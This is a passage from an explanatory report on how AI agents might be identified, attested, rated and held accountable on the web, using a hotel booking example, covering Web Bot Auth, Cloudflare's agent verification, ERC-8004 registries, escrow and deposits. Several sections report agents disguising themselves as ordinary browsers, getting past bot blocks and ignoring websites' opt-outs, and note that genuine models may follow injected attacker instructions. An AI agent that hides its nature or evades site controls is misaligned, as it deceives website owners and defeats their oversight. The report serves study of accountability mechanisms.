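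For agents, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a plan from a workshop they held in August with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. The agent would register with a third party and name a legal person responsible for it. It would receive a pseudonymous identifier, which works like a number plate: the hotel could not learn Ana's name from it, but could ask the registry to trace her if something went wrong. The agent would also file a profile containing

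- the models it uses, the evaluations they have undergone and the company that provides the agent;
- the identity of its principal;
- what it may do, and who approved that;
- other details that matter in its line of work, such as its purpose.

The hotel could ignore the identifier, check only that it exists, or ask for parts of the profile. Sensitive parts could stay with a neutral party until a legal process required their release. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start without a new law.

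Their identifiers are "pairwise", which in identity systems normally means that each counterparty sees a different one. This would stop two hotels from combining their records of Ana's travels, but also from noticing that the same agent had cheated them both. Chan's example of a dozen hotels reporting one instance therefore needs either an identifier they all recognise, with some loss of privacy, or a registry that collects and matches complaints as well as looking up names.

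Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, would encourage owners to register their agents by offering legal benefits. The lowest tier would only give an agent a unique identifier. Higher tiers would add protections such as limited liability, which courts could set aside in cases of abuse.

### Tying the identifier to what actually runs

These records are of little use if the start-up can register one model and run another. The most direct remedy is attestation, which is signed evidence of what software is running. It can come from a processor with a protected area of memory that the rest of the machine cannot alter.

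1. The hotel's server sends the agent a random number, *n*, that it has not used before.
2. The processor has already calculated a hash, *m*, of the software it loaded into the protected area. Engineers call this a measurement. It covers the model only if the software includes the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training.
3. The processor signs *m*, *n*, the time and the agent's public key. It uses a private key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for.
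4. The hotel checks the signature, compares *m* with a published value for the approved software, and confirms that *n* matches and the time is recent.
5. The agent signs its later messages with the key from step 3. The hotel can then tell that they come from the protected software and not from another machine that borrowed its attestation.

The checks in step 4 come from *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025), which proposes adding claims about agents to OpenID Connect. If the checks succeed and the chip has no security flaw, the hotel knows that a machine had loaded exactly this program and these weights when it signed. The hotel then has good evidence that the agent isn't running a cheaper model under an expensive model's name.

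The hotel does not know what Ana told the assistant, or what the assistant read five minutes ago. The start-up could include its standing instructions in the measurement, but the conversation changes with every message, and tools that run on other machines are outside the measurement. So a genuine model may still be following an attacker's instructions.

A more ordinary obstacle is that the start-up in this example rents its model. The weights are on the developer's computers, and a chip in the start-up's server can measure only the start-up's own code, so the developer would have to provide attestation as well. Common systems for naming software inside data centres do not solve this problem. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, note that SPIFFE, one such standard, identifies the machine or packaged program that is running but not the model's weights.

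*OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF in July, addresses updates to agents. An agent's access token could name its main model. If the operator changed that model, it would have to supply fresh evidence before the agent could obtain another token. But the authorization server could not detect an operator that failed to do so, and a token issued just before the change would remain valid until it expired. The draft also lets an agent send individual tasks to other models without changing its stated main model. Short token lifetimes reduce the problem of outdated tokens but do not address this use of other models.

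McGuinness distinguishes an operator's statement about its own agents from evidence rooted in hardware and from a statement by an independent party. An operator must not present its own statement as either of the others. For an assistant on Ana's laptop, the operator would normally confirm only that it had opened a session for her account and linked it to a key, and would not vouch for the laptop.

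### Detecting a substitute from its answers

Without secure hardware, outsiders have to judge the model by what it writes. Ramil and colleagues worry about a fraudster who registers an agent properly, earns a good reputation and then swaps in a malicious model. They propose recording a fingerprint of the agent's normal behaviour and checking its later behaviour against that fingerprint.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tested the related problem of whether a customer can tell when a provider secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers also change a model's output, for example by adding hidden instructions or adjusting how randomly it chooses words. These settings tend to shift all the answers, whereas occasional substitution leaves a few that remain very unlikely to have come from the advertised model. *API-TAIL* looks for those few answers.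 On real responses and artificial mixtures, it detected low rates of substitution with few queries, limited false alarms across a range of honest providers and beat earlier methods adapted to the same task.

That is encouraging for a company that buys access to a model and can send it test questions, but the hotel sees perhaps six messages about one room. An operator could also behave well during tests and switch models later. *Contagious Fingerprints: When LLMs Inherit Another Model's Identity* (2026) studies a version of this in which a relay lets the advertised model answer the first four turns of a conversation and gives the rest to a substitute. The substitute reads the earlier answers before it writes its own, so it may come to resemble the advertised model. One remedy under study is for the auditor to resend the conversation to the official model, which the hotel is unlikely to do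 for a €220 booking.

The start-up may itself have been deceived. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines deceptive claims by "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models. A start-up that bought access from such a reseller could put a false model name on its agents' IDs in good faith.

### When it is still the same agent

Chan and his co-authors propose rules for some of the awkward cases:

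| Event | What happens to the ID |
|---|---|
| Ana reopens a saved session | It keeps its ID |
| She has the assistant redo an answer, then continues with both versions | Each version gets its own ID, linked to the original |
| She combines several running agents into one | The combination gets a new ID, linked to its parts |
| The start-up retrains the assistant on its own data | The half of the identifier that names the system changes, with a link to the old one |

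A user can get around such links by pasting an old conversation into a new session. The operator could look for similar text across a customer's sessions, but *IDs for AI Systems* describes this as invasive and perhaps suitable only where the stakes are high.

Suppose the start-up replaces the assistant's model halfway through Ana's booking. Under Chan's scheme, the system half of the identifier should change. Under McGuinness's draft, the instance keeps its identifier for as long as it runs, and only the statement about its model changes. According to Hsu and colleagues, the change could void the certificate. These answers are compatible because they serve different purposes. The hotel needs an identifier that stays the same if it wants to complain about a promise made at 14:00, but if it relied on a test of the old model, it also needs to know that the test may no longer apply. An ID should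 therefore record the change and keep the earlier history, though it is harder to say whether a good reputation should carry over.

McGuinness notes that a company may register its assistant once with an authorization server and then run thousands of sessions under that single client identifier, so a hotel that blocks the identifier blocks every session. He proposes giving each session a name that stays the same even if its keys change. A sub-agent would present its own evidence, and its token would also list the agent that created it, so a misbehaving assistant could not escape its record by passing work to a sub-agent. If the sub-agent runs on another company's platform, this depends on the two companies trusting each other's servers.

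In her account of the IETF's discussion of software and instance identifiers, Flanagan also asks what a service needs to know about a sub-agent. The hotel may need only the booking helper's spending limit during booking, but may need the helper's full ancestry if there is a dispute. In July, McGuinness's draft was still an individual submission without the backing of a working group.

Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to work for agents whether they last 20 milliseconds or 20 years, and to track copies and mergers. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), an article on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, largely avoids the problem of telling copies apart. It proposes that agents hold their money and computing resources through a registered legal entity, an "A-corp", so that those resources could be legally seized whichever copy had misbehaved. This might make a fine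 easier to collect, but the hotel would still need an instance's identifier to stop the copy holding its rooms.

### What deployed agents disclose

Agents on the market at the end of 2025 were far from having individual identifiers and records. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat assistants, 5 browser agents and 13 products for automating business tasks. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI.

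| How the agent appears to websites | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Publishes a stable name and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Uses a browser name like Chrome's and home or local network addresses | 6 |
| Signs its requests cryptographically | 1 |

Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. The hotel can use a signature or a published address to identify which company's product is visiting, but not which instance of it.

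Staufer and colleagues' counts are better evidence of how little developers had documented than of how often a hotel would meet a disguised agent. They come from public documents, not tests of the agents' behaviour, so the figure of 21 does not mean that 21 agents hide what they are. Only four developers sent substantive comments on the entries. Many of the business products may rarely visit a stranger's website, and their makers generally leave disclosure to the customer. The counts are also nearly a year old.

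Some of the disguise was deliberate, however. Browser Use advertised that its agent could get past systems that block bots and browse "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity justifies ignoring websites' instructions to bots by arguing that an assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant.

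## The view that large intermediaries should vouch for agents

Suppose Ana's assistant arrives with a valid token and its own identifier, both issued by the start-up, which the hotel's owner has never heard of. Perhaps a dozen agents visit his site each week, too few for him to learn which companies' agents pay and which hold rooms without paying. Cloudflare may have seen the same assistant at thousands of other websites that morning, and Visa and Mastercard can see which purchases end in disputes. Supporters of this view want companies like these to recognise agents, rate them and exclude the bad ones. The owner would then need to trust one or two large firms instead of judging every start-up himself.

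Cloudflare makes the case in terms of risk and trust. *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, by Lee and Elmore, defines risk as the chance that a particular request is harmful, and trust as something that builds up over time from a visitor's reputation. In their example, someone who keeps ringing a doorbell late at night is alarming until the door camera shows that it is a best friend. A hotel has no such history with most agents, but a company that sees them across many websites might.

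Lee and Elmore also describe Precursor, a Cloudflare system that monitors a visitor's behaviour, such as cursor movements, throughout a visit. In 24 hours it made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 zones, which are roughly customers' domains. Suspicious behaviour often began partway through a visit, and some visits passed from a person to an agent and back. A check made only at the start of a visit would miss both. But Lee and Elmore give no error rate, and Cloudflare's bot detection missed most of the agents in Wang and colleagues' test, so seeing a lot of traffic doesn't guarantee that a company classifies it correctly.

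The card networks are more concerned about lost sales. "Merchants shouldn't have to choose between blocking bots and serving real customers," Visa's Jack Forestell said in an announcement by Cloudflare (2025). The hotel faces that choice on its booking page, where a filter that blocks scripts may also block paying guests' agents.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Most of these schemes build on Web Bot Auth, the protocol for signing web requests. Its current version is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an IETF draft by engineers at Cloudflare and Google. They want to let websites recognise returning agents without any prior arrangement. They argue that network addresses are poorly suited to this, because dedicated addresses are expensive and take specialist knowledge to manage. An agent could agree a password with a few partner websites, but not with every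 site on the internet.

Suppose the start-up owns the domain `travel-assistant.example` and the hotel owns `hotel.example`.

1. The start-up generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a key directory, a file at a reserved address on its domain.
2. When the assistant looks for a room, the start-up's software assembles a text to sign. The text contains the hotel's domain, the start-up's domain, the time of signing, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the key and the label `web-bot-auth`.
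3. The software signs the text with the private key and adds three headers, which are labelled lines that travel with a web request.
4. The hotel's server fetches the key directory and picks the key with the matching fingerprint. It keeps a copy of the directory for later requests.
5. The server rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, then checks the signature and the expiry time.

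A request sent at 14:00 on 5 December might look like this, with the long strings shortened:

```
GET /rooms?nights=2 HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://travel-assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796479200; expires=1796479260;
    keyid="NFcW..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:jdq0...:
```

`Signature-Agent` gives the domain where the hotel can find the key. `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers, with `@authority` standing for the hotel's domain, and `Signature` holds the signature. A network such as Cloudflare's can check the signature for the hotel, so the owner doesn't need to install anything.

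The server must record which directory each key came from. Otherwise a fraudster could publish a key on his own domain, wait for the server to store it, and then use it to sign a request that names the start-up's domain. A server that looked up keys by fingerprint alone would find his key, accept the signature and attribute the request to the start-up. The start-up could not prevent this, because the server would never consult the start-up's directory.

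Sometimes the server cannot complete the check, for instance because the start-up's directory is offline. Meunier and Major propose that websites treat such a request as unverified rather than invalid, and fall back on their other methods of judging bots.

### What a valid signature leaves open

The signature in the example covers the hotel's domain but not the page or the contents of the request. Anyone who copied it could attach it to a different request to the hotel until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it does not check for reused signatures. Agents can also sign the page's address and a hash of the contents, but the draft does not require them to.

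A stolen private key is a more serious problem, because the thief can keep producing new signatures. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. The start-up can remove the key from its directory, but a website may keep accepting it until the website's stored copy of the directory expires. The sample directory in the draft lets websites keep a copy for 24 hours, so the thief could go on using the key for up to a day after its removal.

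Even without any theft, the signature identifies only the agent platform, not its user. All the start-up's customers may share one key, in which case the hotel cannot tell Ana's assistant from that of a customer who never pays. Meunier and Major advise against giving each person a key because websites could use it to track them. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a platform on which other companies run agents, signs its browser traffic with one key for the whole service, according to Rijo, so the hotel could tell that a request came from Amazon's platform but not which company's agent sent it. Amazon plans to add separate keys for its customers.

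The protocol also barely covers how several companies work together. If Ana's assistant uses a remote browser that another company runs, both can sign the request. The signatures show that the browser forwarded a request signed by the assistant, but not that the assistant had authorized the browser to act for it. Meunier and Major leave delegation to other standards. Flanagan mentions a separate session on tracing delegation at the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco.

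Dishonest operators can sign requests too, and Web Bot Auth gives websites no way to share their opinions of an agent with each other. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares this to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it. The companies that check the signatures also vouch for the agents.

### Who signs and who checks

Cloudflare added signatures to its Verified Bots programme in July 2025. An operator registers its key directory with Cloudflare, which then checks signatures automatically for the websites it serves. In August 2025 Cloudflare created a separate category for "signed agents". Lee lists three conditions for it: an end user generally directs the agent, the platform it runs on signs its requests, and the agent complies with Cloudflare's policy. Ana's assistant would belong in this category.

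| Company | Role in Web Bot Auth |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signs requests from ChatGPT's agent |
| Google | Signs some requests from its Google-Agent, as an experiment |
| Amazon | Signs browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore |
| Browserbase | Rents out remote browsers to AI applications and supports signing |
| Cloudflare | Checks signatures for websites on its network |

Rijo reports that Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have also added support. He notes that most checking happens on a network in front of the website rather than on the website's own server. This makes sense for a twelve-room hotel, because the network can fetch the start-up's key once and use it for all the websites it serves.

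Google advises websites to keep checking network addresses by default and to treat signatures as a supplement. Some of Google's own agents send unsigned requests, so a hotel's website that accepted only signed ones would turn those agents away.

The IETF has not yet approved Meunier and Major's draft as a standard. It chartered the Web Bot Auth working group in October 2025, but the group did not adopt the draft until 1 September 2026. By then Cloudflare had been using the protocol for more than a year. The September version expires on 5 March 2027 unless it is updated or replaced.

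### At the hotel's checkout

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, which the two networks developed with Cloudflare in October 2025, build on the same signatures. Mastercard and Rabobank, a Dutch bank, have since completed the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands.

Ana's assistant has found the room for €220 and opens the payment page. Scripts that test stolen card numbers also visit payment pages, so a filter may well block unfamiliar software there. With a signature, the filter can recognise the start-up's assistant and let it through, and the hotel can then charge Ana's card.

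Signing only the hotel's domain would be too weak for this step, because someone who copied the request could reuse the signature with different dates or a different price. The assistant should also sign the page's address and a hash of the booking details, and the hotel should accept each signature only once. Web Bot Auth makes these precautions optional, so a payment scheme has to require them.

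A card network has one clear advantage over the login systems that Kasselman and colleagues describe. Ana and the hotel may not share a login provider, but her bank and the hotel's bank both follow the network's rules, which already cover disputed charges. The network could also exclude a platform whose agents caused too many disputes. Payment mandates are meant to show that Ana agreed to this particular room, since neither the signature nor the card number does.

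### From checking names to scoring conduct

Verified bots used to pass through Cloudflare automatically. The Decoder reports that in July 2026 Cloudflare began to decide access by a bot's category, so the "Verified" label was no longer enough. Cloudflare also introduced BotBase, a directory that classifies bots by purpose and by how they use a website's content. Lee and Elmore explain that BotBase can include badly behaved bots as well as good ones, and that a bot that abuses websites' trust will lose its verified status.

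Cloudflare went further on 16 October. *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (Cloudflare, 2026) announced that it would keep evaluating bots after approving them. It compares verification to a driving licence, which shows that someone passed a test but not how they will drive. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, describes two checks:

- whether the bot obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that bots should not fetch;
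- whether it slows down after the website replies with error 429, "Too Many Requests".

The results place each bot in a trust band based on how consistently it respects websites' preferences. Cloudflare plans to publish the bands and later let customers choose the band below which they treat a bot differently. In October the system was running only inside Cloudflare, which had set no date for customers to use it.

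This is a sensible way to judge a crawler that fetches a million pages. It is less useful for Ana's assistant, which might make forty requests, obey robots.txt and then book a room for a guest who never arrives. Cloudflare's two checks would not detect the missing guest. The hotel or the card network would have to report it, and Web Bot Auth has no channel for such reports.

### One user behind a shared agent

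A score for the whole assistant also does not help when only one of its users misbehaves. Cloudflare has acknowledged that blocking an agent platform after an attack may also block honest users "who just want to order pizza".

Cloudflare's answer is a Hashed User ID, a code that its own network generates to represent one user's account. The ID appeared in October in *Follow the thread* (Cloudflare, 2026), which introduced a dashboard for investigating account abuse. In November, Cloudflare presented it as a way for websites to act against one account behind a shared agent. If a fraudster used the travel assistant to hold forty rooms through the reservation site, the site could block the code for his account and keep serving the assistant's other customers.

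The method works best where users have accounts. It would help the reservation site more than a hotel that lets guests book without registering. A fraudster could also open another account and get another code, unless the site made new accounts hard to get.

The identifier was one of three controls in a paper about agents that run on remote computers. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the paper's central rule, which Cloudflare calls the Intermediation Principle. Under this rule, users and websites should keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities when an agent comes between them. The hotel should be able to recognise Ana, serve her and hold her accountable as if she had visited its website herself. The agent and its operator should also be accountable, because an agent can do things that no person could, such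 as working around the clock on many tasks at once.

The other two controls let websites see which agents visit and block some of them only on pages with advertisements. *See the agents, set the terms* (Cloudflare, 2026) had announced similar features for personal agents a day earlier. In the longer term, Cloudflare wants open standards that let an agent prove what it is and whom it works for. It has announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take this work to standards bodies, but has not named the members.

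### The gatekeeper objection

The main objection is that a few companies could decide which agents may use the web. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* welcomes the signatures but criticises the Cloudflare list behind them as centralised and curated. To join the list, operators have to apply, comply with Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic, and they can be removed if they become inactive. Agent Community describes this as quality control for Cloudflare's paying customers and gatekeeping for the wider web.

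The traffic requirement is particularly hard for small operators to meet. One version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* requires more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, because Cloudflare finds bots by sampling traffic and could miss a rare one. If Ana wrote her own agent and used it for one trip a year, it would never qualify. A new travel company might also have trouble, because it needs access to websites to attract the customers who would generate the traffic.

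Cloudflare can also remove an agent it has approved. In August 2025 it took Perplexity's bot off its verified list and added rules to detect the bot. Cloudflare said the bot had visited websites that had opted out of scraping and had tried to get around their blocks. Rijo adds that the crawler identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser after websites blocked its declared name. If that account is right, the removal was reasonable and many websites benefited. However, Cloudflare gathered the evidence, judged the case and imposed the penalty itself.

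Cloudflare has a commercial interest in these decisions. In July 2025 it began a trial of charging crawlers for access, the same day it added signatures to its Verified Bots programme. A website can't easily bill a crawler without knowing whose it is. *The Internet has a second audience* (Cloudflare, 2026) promotes tools for deciding who gets in and charging them for access. Cloudflare also sells to people who use agents. According to Fortune (2026), it offers them a permanent web address that their agents can present as an identity, and a wallet the agents can pay from. Ana could therefore use a Cloudflare identity and a Cloudflare wallet to book a room through a website where Cloudflare decides whether her agent gets in.

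This gives Cloudflare a reason to favour its own customers, though it doesn't show that the company has done so. An operator that suspected favouritism would find it hard to prove from outside. The journalist Mathew Ingram raises this worry in the title of his essay *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, but he also credits the company with making the internet safer.

### An open protocol and a private list

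Supporters can reply that anyone may use Web Bot Auth without Cloudflare's permission. The start-up can publish its keys on its own domain, and the hotel can check them on its own server. Meunier and Major say that a website can learn nothing about a visitor from a missing signature, and that their draft gives websites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. The protocol also allows an association of hotels to publish its own list of trusted key directories. Cloudflare itself, together with Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, proposed a format for such lists in October 2025.

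This reply is stronger on the protocol than on access. The hotel's owner is unlikely to run his own checks and will probably keep whatever settings his network provider recommends. If most small websites do the same, an agent left off Cloudflare's list may have a valid signature that few websites act on. Browserbase compares its agents' signatures to a passport, and a passport is more useful when more places accept it. Operators therefore have a strong reason to seek approval first from the company with the most websites, which makes that company's approval even more valuable.

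Competition could limit this power. Browserbase is working with other anti-bot companies as well as Cloudflare, and websites can change provider. An operator that one company refuses could still reach websites that rely on another, at least if the second company makes its own assessment instead of copying the first one's list.

A better argument for this view is that large intermediaries have bargaining power. The hotel's owner cannot negotiate with Google about how it uses his website, but a company that represents millions of websites can. Cloudflare's *Say it once* sets conditions that a company's crawler must meet to avoid being blocked on websites that refuse AI training. For example, the company must let websites opt out of AI summaries and show publicly that refusing training does not hurt their search results. *Have it both ways* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes a model shared with Apple,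 Google and Microsoft. Small websites would have had little chance of obtaining such terms on their own. Cloudflare has this influence because it can block crawlers on so many websites at once, which also worries its critics.

The available figures don't establish how concentrated the checking of agents has become. Cloudflare's figures for bots' share of traffic don't measure how much of that traffic Cloudflare controls. The count of 73,438 zones covers one Cloudflare product on one day and has no equivalent from a competitor. The market for checking signatures had barely begun by the end of 2025, when almost none of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index signed their requests. A better measure would be the share of agents' visits that depend on one company's list, or the share of websites that an agent can still use after that company removes it from the list.

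## The view that open registries, reputation and deposits should replace gatekeepers

Suppose Ana's assistant has made ten thousand honest bookings and Cloudflare drops it from its list of signed agents. The hotel in Porto cannot look up those bookings because the records are private and scattered across websites and card networks. Supporters of this view want agents from different companies and countries to share a record that anyone can read and no company can close.

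They also place less weight on legal names. The hotel's owner is unlikely to sue a start-up in another country over €220, so knowing its registered name gives him little protection. He would gain more from seeing how the start-up's agents had treated other hotels, and from knowing that someone had set the money aside before he held the room.

The best-known version of this idea is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the public blockchain Ethereum. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), who work for the wallet maker MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation and Google, published its first draft in August 2025. They want agents to be able to find and choose each other without an existing relationship. In DL News' *How Ethereum’s AI push can counter ‘menace’ of tech giants*, De Rossi warns that the alternative is something like an app store, where a few companies decide whom he can reach. He contrasts public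 reviews with Amazon's, which Amazon owns and can remove.

### A log that no company owns

A public blockchain is a log that many computers each keep a copy of. To add an entry, a user signs it with a private key and sends it to the network. The computers agree on the order of new entries, and each updates its copy in the same way. If one company altered an old entry, its copy would no longer match the others.

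*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) explains that a signed log kept by the company alone would not be enough. The signatures would prove who wrote the remaining entries, but the company could still delete others.

A blockchain can also run smart contracts, programs that every computer on the network executes identically. A transaction that breaks a contract's rules fails, whoever sends it. A successful transaction takes effect as a whole, so a contract cannot take Ana's money without also recording her payment. Users pay a fee, called gas, for the computing and storage they use.

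The contracts may be easier to change than the log. Chain.Love's *erc-8004-contracts*, an adaptation of the official code for another blockchain, describes the identity registry as upgradeable, which means that whoever controls it can replace its code. Old transactions would remain visible and anyone could see the change, which is an improvement on a private list, but the controller of an upgradeable contract could still change who may register or how the contract averages reviews.

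### The three registries

ERC-8004 defines three smart contracts:

| Registry | What it holds | Who can add to it | In the booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A number for each agent, its owner and a link to its description | Anyone who pays the fee | The hotel's agent is number 4127 |
| Reputation | Scores, with labels for what they measure | Any address except those of the agent's owner and approved operators | Ana's assistant gives the hotel 90 |
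| Validation | Requests to check an agent's work, and the results | The agent's owner or operator makes the request, and the chosen validator answers | A checking service confirms a price calculation |

The link in the identity registry leads to a registration file, which usually sits outside the blockchain. A shortened file for the hotel might look like this:

```
{ "name": "Porto hotel bookings",
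  "services": [{ "name": "A2A",
                 "endpoint": "https://hotel.example/agent" }],
  "registrations": [{ "agentId": 4127,
                      "agentRegistry": "eip155:8453:0x8004..." }],
  "supportedTrust": ["reputation", "crypto-economic"] }
```

`services` gives an address where other agents can reach this one. A2A is Google's protocol for messages between agents. `registrations` names the blockchain and contract that hold the agent's number. `supportedTrust` lists the evidence the hotel offers, and an agent that leaves it empty is using the registry only so that others can find it.

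Anyone can write such a file, including someone with no hotel. The owner can publish a second file on the hotel's website to prove that the same party controls both, but this step is optional. Owners can also sell their agents' numbers. The contract then clears the payment address, but the reviews stay with the number, so a fraudster could buy a hotel agent with a good record.

A review contains a whole number, a number of decimal places and up to two labels. For example, 9977 with two decimal places means 99.77, and the labels should show whether that is a rating, a percentage or a response time. The reviewer can link to a longer file with proof of payment. Reviewers can mark a review as revoked, but the original stays in the log. Anyone can attach a reply, so the hotel could answer a complaint by showing that it had paid a refund.

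An interim draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* let people review an agent only if the agent had authorized them when it accepted the job. The working version dropped this condition. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reviewer now needs no deposit, no registration and no earlier dealings with the agent. An agent can therefore no longer block a bad review by withholding authorization, but people who have never used the agent can review it too. The contract's one firm rule is that owners and operators may not review their own agents, but it is enforced by comparing addresses, so an owner with a second address can get around it.

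A program that wants an average score has to say whose reviews to count. The contract then calculates

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ *v*ᵢ/10^*d*ᵢ

over the *n* reviews from those reviewers that carry the chosen labels. If Ana's assistant trusts three reviewers who gave the hotel 95, 90 and 70, it gets 85. Another guest's assistant may trust different people and get 40 for the same hotel. The standard's designers expect other organisations to work out which reviewers deserve trust, and to build scoring services and insurance on the public data.

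ERC-8004 also doesn't cover payments, penalties or what Ana allowed. In an Ethereum Magicians forum thread about the standard, a developer who had built on it for several months reported needing a separate program, under the user's control, to enforce spending limits. An agent's number and reviews cannot show that Ana agreed to spend €220, so open registries still need something like the tokens and mandates described earlier.

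### Paying for small things at once

Coinbase launched x402, a payment protocol, in May 2025. It is named after the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which had seen little use. If the hotel charges one cent for an up-to-date list of available rooms, its server answers a request from Ana's assistant with code 402 and the price. The assistant signs a payment and repeats the request. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* explains that an outside service called a facilitator then checks the payment and completes it on the blockchain. The server then sends the list.

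The assistant doesn't need an account with the hotel and pays in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Some large companies still back the open system, since Coinbase and Cloudflare created a foundation to promote x402.

Ana loses a cent if the list is useless, but if she pays €220 the same way for a hotel that does not exist, she has little hope of recovering the money.

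### Holding the money until checkout

Escrow is the usual remedy when neither side wants to go first. Someone holds the buyer's money until the seller has delivered. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, give this job to a smart contract. Each job has a client who pays, a provider who does the work, and an evaluator, the only party who can approve the finished work. With all the parts in place, Ana's booking would go like this:

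1. Her assistant searches a directory built from the identity registry, finds the hotel's agent and reads its registration file.
2. It asks the reputation registry how reviewers it trusts have scored the hotel.
3. The two agents settle on €220. The assistant creates a job that names the hotel's agent as provider, a travel-dispute service as evaluator, and a deadline three days after checkout.
4. The assistant pays €220 into the contract. The owner can see the money there, so he holds the room.
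5. Ana stays for two nights, and the hotel's agent submits a fingerprint of the record of her stay.
6. The evaluator approves, and the contract pays the hotel, minus any platform fee.
7. The assistant posts a review with a reference to the payment.

If Ana arrives and finds no hotel, the evaluator rejects the job and the contract refunds her. The owner is protected too, because Ana cannot take the money back on her own once it is in the contract. He therefore has good reason to expect payment, even though he doesn't know who she is.

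This makes free cancellation awkward, because after step 4 only the evaluator can end the job before the deadline. If Ana cancels, she has to rely on the evaluator to release her money. The standard allows her to be the evaluator, but then she could complete her stay and reject the job afterwards. The hotel is also at risk, because if the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, anyone can then trigger a refund to Ana, even if she stayed there.

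Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest evaluator can decide however it likes, and that the standard provides no way to appeal. For valuable jobs, they suggest relying on the evaluator's reputation or deposit. Ana and the hotel have more freedom to choose who judges their dispute than they would with a card network, but they also have more work to do. A twelve-room hotel may just accept whichever evaluator its booking software suggests. If most hotels did the same, a few evaluators could become gatekeepers too.

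### Deposits that an agent can lose

A refund does not cover the extra cost of the expensive room that Ana has to find at midnight. AgentBond, which its developers describe in the forum thread, would compensate her from a stake, a deposit that an agent forfeits if it fails. The hotel's agent might lock up €100 before taking the booking. In a dispute, three reviewers would compare the original request with what the agent delivered. If two of them side with Ana, she gets the €100 as well as her refund.

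Stakes can also protect customers who pay in advance without escrow. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, compare what an agent can gain by cheating with what it would lose. In a simplified version that assumes a cheat always loses the deposit, honesty pays when

*G* < *V* + *K* + *S*,

where *G* is the immediate gain from cheating, *V* is the future business that the agent's good name would have brought, *K* is the cost of getting back into the market and *S* is the stake. Suppose a fake hotel could take €220 from one guest and would lose €50 in future business and other costs. A stake of more than €170 would make the fraud unprofitable. But if it could take advance payments from twenty guests, its gain would be €4,400, and the stake would have to exceed €4,350. A fixed deposit therefore becomes too small as an agent takes on more business.

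However, honest agents must post deposits too. Gatta and colleagues note that larger deposits discourage cheating but make honest work more expensive. A family hotel may need that €4,350 for wages, while a large chain would hardly notice it, so deposits can keep out small businesses much as Cloudflare's traffic requirement does. Someone must also decide when an agent has failed, and a careless decision would cost an honest hotel its deposit.

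### Stronger checks for larger sums

De Rossi and colleagues want the level of security to rise with the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to diagnosing a patient. The standard sets no thresholds, but its options might apply to the hotel as follows:

| Deal | Possible protection |
|---|---|
| One cent for a list of rooms | Reviews |
| €220 for two nights | Reviews and escrow |
| €9,000 in advance for a conference group | Reviews and a large stake |
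| A week of automated pricing for the whole hotel | Re-running the calculation, or hardware attestation |

DL News reports that De Rossi expects reviews to be the main check at first, with stronger checks for agents that have more responsibility than booking flights. This suggests that booking Ana's hotel room would require some of the weakest checks.

AgentChain, another project in the forum thread, describes a practical way to check work by re-running it. The customer puts the payment in escrow, and the agent doing the calculation deposits collateral and publishes its result. Anyone then has 24 hours to challenge the result, or up to 48 when the network is busy. If someone does, the two sides divide the calculation into parts, find the first part on which they disagree, and divide that part again. With eight parts per round, they can narrow four billion steps to one in eleven rounds, because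 8¹¹ is about 8.6 billion. That step settles the dispute, and the winner collects both deposits and the payment.

Re-execution works only if two computers that follow the same steps get the same result. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a checker would also need to reproduce the same random choices. Re-execution suits digital work, but it can't check a physical service such as Ana's two nights in Porto. Disputes about rooms, parcels or meals will still depend on someone's judgment of the evidence.

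### A separate record for each kind of work

A single average score can also hide what an agent is good at. Ana's assistant may have an excellent record with restaurants and a poor one with hotels. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes replacing the score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each specific to one context. The hotel's agent might hold one credential from a travel association for honouring reservations and another from a payment company for prompt refunds.

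Chishti and colleagues develop a related idea for agents that write and check software. Each agent would have a separate "reputation card" for each type of task, and recent, carefully checked work would count for more. They imagine two agents competing to audit the security of a program that handles $10 million:

| | Agent α | Agent β |
|---|---|---|
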